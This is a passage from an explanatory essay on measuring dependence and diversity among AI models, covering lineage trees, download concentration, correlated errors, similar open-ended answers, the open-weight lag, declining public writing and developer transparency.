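A is 1 if one model comes directly from the other and 0 if not. With data on 2,934 models, using ancestry raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by as much as 7 to 10 percentage points compared with ignoring it. Inheritance is the obvious explanation, because a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's parameters, though the prediction doesn't prove that the child got its ability from the parent. Inheritance also means that a leaderboard with thousands of entries contains far fewer independent achievements.

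The trees leave out many connections between models. They contain about 191,000 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, roughly one for every ten models on the site. A model without a link may be new, or its developer may not have filled in the tag. The trees also count different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as separate families. They would not connect Olmo 3 with the Alibaba models that supplied its practice answers, because the trees follow only inherited parameters.

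Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover missing links from the models' behaviour. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and the model's descendants keep some of this increase. Suppose a developer trains a base model on legal questions and then trains the result on medical ones. The final model fits both legal and medical examples better than the base model does. It fits only the medical examples better than the legal model does, so the legal model must be its parent. In 25 artificial trees, most of them with seven models, the method found 74% of the true parents when it had the original training examples. Guessing would find about 17%. However, the researchers knew every model in each tree, the root and all the possible tasks. An outsider knows much less, so the method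 suits checking a suspected link better than mapping all of Hugging Face.

### Concentration

Many developers may depend on a few, and economists have standard measures for this. The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of all market shares. If four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

The index is the chance that two randomly chosen downloads come from the same developer. It would be 0.25 for four developers with equal shares of downloads and 1 for a single developer. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same concentration, here about 3.3.

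*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) applied the index to Hugging Face's internal records of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face. The team counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses.

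| Origin of the model | Share of downloads, all years | Share for models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International and online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Everyone else | 10.5% | 5.9% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Downloads then became less concentrated across models, developers and countries, as thousands of people began to adapt image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Concentration rose again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

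As with the Shapley value, the result depends on how one groups the contributors. The recent shares by country give an index of about 0.23 if all unaffiliated users count as one country and all online groups as another. If each of these categories is instead treated as many tiny contributors, it adds almost nothing, and the index drops to about 0.06.

The ranking of developers also depends on who gets credit for an adapted model. lmstudio-community is the most downloaded developer of recent models, with 16.4% of downloads, but it mainly repackages other developers' models so that they run more easily. In their charts of trends over time, Longpre and colleagues instead assign each download to the developer of the base model, who paid for most of the training. They consider it equally valid to credit whoever made the model convenient to use.

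Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used. A hobbyist may download a model and never open it, while a company may download one once and serve it to millions of customers. The data also exclude closed models, which account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue according to research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that Longpre and colleagues cite. The download figures are therefore evidence that the open part of the ecosystem has become more Chinese and less dominated by American companies, but not evidence of whose models people rely on most.

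### Joint ability and shared failure

Ten developers with equal market shares might still offer ten nearly identical models. Researchers check how much models differ by comparing which tasks they solve. Suppose three models each solve 60% of a set of tasks. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail on a given task is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so at least one model solves 93.6% of the tasks. If they all solve exactly the same tasks, that figure is only 60%.

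Epoch AI made this comparison on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Over 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below half. Adding every other model run Epoch AI had on file raised the share to 57%. Other models therefore solved some problems that GPT-5 did not solve in repeated attempts, but fewer than one might expect from a large and varied collection. Newer models have since gone well beyond both figures.

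On multiple-choice tests, joint ability is easy to overestimate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. The best model scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But 15 people guessing at random would on average include at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of the questions, so the 98.4% is very weak evidence of joint knowledge.

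The 15 models scored about 74.5% on average. If they were equally good and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model. When models were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test that made the models look more alike. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models didn't have, and one contained an error.

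In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared failure on a much larger scale. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

| Test results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

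Accurate models often agree simply because they are usually right. Two models that each score 90% must agree on at least 80% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models clustered together by overall agreement regardless of who made them, but this could happen even if their mistakes had nothing in common. Kim and colleagues use a measure that avoids this problem by counting only errors. On that measure, more accurate models still agreed more, even after allowing for shared developers and similar sizes. Strong models seem to be converging in their mistakes as well as in their correct answers.

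The comparison with random choice exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A good examiner includes a common misconception among the options, and two people who had never met might both choose it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that accounts for how often each model picks each option. In a small check on 46 science questions, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but one of the comparisons used only 12 such questions and was not statistically significant.

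Shared errors can also point to undocumented dependence between models. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Similar training data alone is very hard to accept as an explanation for agreement that close, though the agreement doesn't show what the connection is.

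Shared failure can affect who gets a job interview. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of the applicants would have received no interviews. Instead, about 20% received none. Not all of this is harmful, since 20 careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. But an applicant misjudged by one model can't count on another to correct the mistake.

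### Similar answers to open questions

When a request has no correct answer, researchers can compare the wording and ideas of models' responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. It converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how closely the lists point in the same direction. For 25 leading models, the average similarity between two different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models produced exactly the same words.

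A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Randomly paired responses to different prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this only as a guide to the scale. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format, so they will be similar even if they contain different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured such pairs and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Responses in the original research exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain the whole effect.

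The two teams also looked in detail at one prompt, which asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang's team described two main clusters of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In new responses from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5%, and many rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. They also found that changing the prompt made responses more varied. Models can therefore produce more variety than they do by default, so measuring only their default answers understates what they could contribute together.

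A matched set of answers from people is missing, and people might also compare time to a river more often than to anything else. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks and, as Kim and colleagues report, found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. That supports a real effect, though the tasks were different. Neither kind of comparison identifies the cause, which could be shared web pages, training on other models' output, or similar post-training.

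### How quickly abilities spread

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Researchers can calculate a lag like this by placing models on a common capability scale and measuring the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open-weight model matching it. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from many benchmarks, four months of normal progress is about a third of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the estimate is right, a company that keeps its weights private usually has a short head start on any particular ability.

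The lag depends on the pace of progress as well as the gap in ability. If the best closed model scores 100, the best open-weight model scores 95, and the frontier rises by 15 points a year, the lag is four months. If the frontier rises twice as fast, the lag falls to two months, even though the gap is still five points. A new release on either side can also change the estimate suddenly, because only a few models are at the frontier at any time.

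The figure has several other limits. Benchmarks cover only some abilities, and a developer that prepares its model for well-known tests will appear to have caught up more than it has. Closed developers may use a model internally for months before they release it, so the lag measured from public releases understates the real one. Not everyone can run a model whose weights are public. According to Longpre and colleagues, the mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was about 20 billion parameters, but the median was 406 million, so most downloads were of small models.

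A short lag does not show that open-weight developers reached an ability independently, because they may have used published methods, hired the same specialists or trained on a closed model's answers. The four-month lag measures how fast an ability becomes available, whatever the route. If closed developers stopped making progress, open-weight developers might slow down too, and the lag could not be used to predict that.

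### Whether people keep writing

All these measures describe existing models. Later models will also need new writing, and AI may reduce the supply by giving people less reason to publish. Some of the best-known sources were already in decline, though, so AI can't be blamed for all of their losses.

Stack Overflow is the clearest case. The number of questions peaked around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Gergely Orosz reported in his newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* that by May 2025 people were asking about as few questions a month as in 2009, when the site was new. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs tried to separate AI's effect from the older trend. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics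 forums, where ChatGPT was not yet much help.

If posting falls from 100 to 60 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 80 on the other sites, the general decline accounts for the drop to 80, and ChatGPT for the further drop from 80 to 60, which is 25%. The study's actual estimate was also about 25%, within six months of ChatGPT's release. If some Russian and Chinese programmers found a way to use ChatGPT, the true effect was larger. Experienced users and beginners both posted less, and the average rating of posts did not improve, so the missing posts were probably not just the poor ones. Some of this knowledge still exists, since people now ask chatbots their questions, but it is in company logs instead of on a public website.

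The evidence for Wikipedia is more mixed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that page views by people had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, and blamed both AI and the growing use of social media for information. The figure has no comparison group, and it depends on distinguishing people from programs, which the foundation had just found harder than it thought. Editing seems to have changed less. Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl compared 12 language editions, some from countries with ChatGPT and some without, and found little evidence of any effect on the number of edits or editors, though their data covered only the early period of ChatGPT. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked in 2007, so its long decline can't be due to chatbots. Fewer readers could still mean fewer new editors later, because most editors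 start as readers.

Crawler restrictions are easier to attribute to AI because many of them name AI companies' crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 websites that supply common training corpora. Within about a year, new restrictions covered at least 5% of all the text in the C4 corpus and at least 28% of the text from its most important actively maintained sources. The restrictions mainly limit how much new text is available to developers that respect them, because crawlers can ignore them and they do not remove text that developers have already collected.

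Writers may also stop publishing if nobody visits their pages. The Pew Research Center (2025) followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not account for the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others. People clicked on a source named in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one, so naming a source sends it very few readers.

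### What outsiders can't find out

Most of these measurements would be better if developers published more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks how much they publish. Its researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses where its training data came from, and give one point for each indicator met. In the 2025 edition, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers changed the indicators and added companies between the editions, so the fall in the average does not show that the same companies disclosed that much less.

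Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. Without a list of training data, nobody can complete a dependency map or say which writers a model learned from. Without compute figures, comparisons such as those by Mertens and colleagues rely on estimates. Without usage data, researchers use download counts instead, which don't exist for closed models.

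Openness has also declined among models that anyone can download. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose training data was disclosed and available accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only about 39% in 2025. These figures cover the most downloaded models, which make up about half of all downloads. Because the figures are weighted by downloads, part of the fall may reflect changes in which models are popular rather than in any developer's practices.

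A high transparency score means that a company has answered many questions, not that its answers are complete or that its model depends on a wider range of people. Naming data suppliers and describing the hardware each earn one point, although only the names would help someone work out who contributed.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Which models would a fault in this model or dataset affect? | Dependency map | Unrecorded parents and training on other models' output |
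| Whose models do people download? | Shares and the Herfindahl index | Closed models and actual use |
| How much could all the models solve between them? | Tasks that at least one model solves | Lucky guesses, and how to pick the right answer |
| Would a second model catch the first one's mistake? | Agreement when both are wrong | The reason they agree |
| How soon does an ability become available to others? | Open-weight lag | The cost of running the model, and where the ability came from |
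| Will later models have new human writing to learn from? | Posts, edits and crawler restrictions | Writing that people now share only with chatbots |
| What can an outsider check? | Transparency index | Whether the disclosures are true |

None of these measures gives the percentage of capability that comes from collective human contributions, but they are useful for decisions. A hospital that wants a second model to check the first should look at the errors the two models share. A government worried about the supply of public knowledge should look at posting and editing.

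A single score for the health of the ecosystem can hide important changes. Suppose the Herfindahl index for downloads falls from 0.30 to 0.10 in a year because hundreds of people release their own versions of one excellent open-weight model. Over the same year, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer rises from 40% to 60% because so many of them now share a parent. If both measures are converted to marks out of 100, variety of suppliers rises from 70 to 90 and independence of errors falls from 60 to 40, so the average stays at 65. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first would see no change in the score, even though the second model had become much less likely to catch the first one's mistakes.
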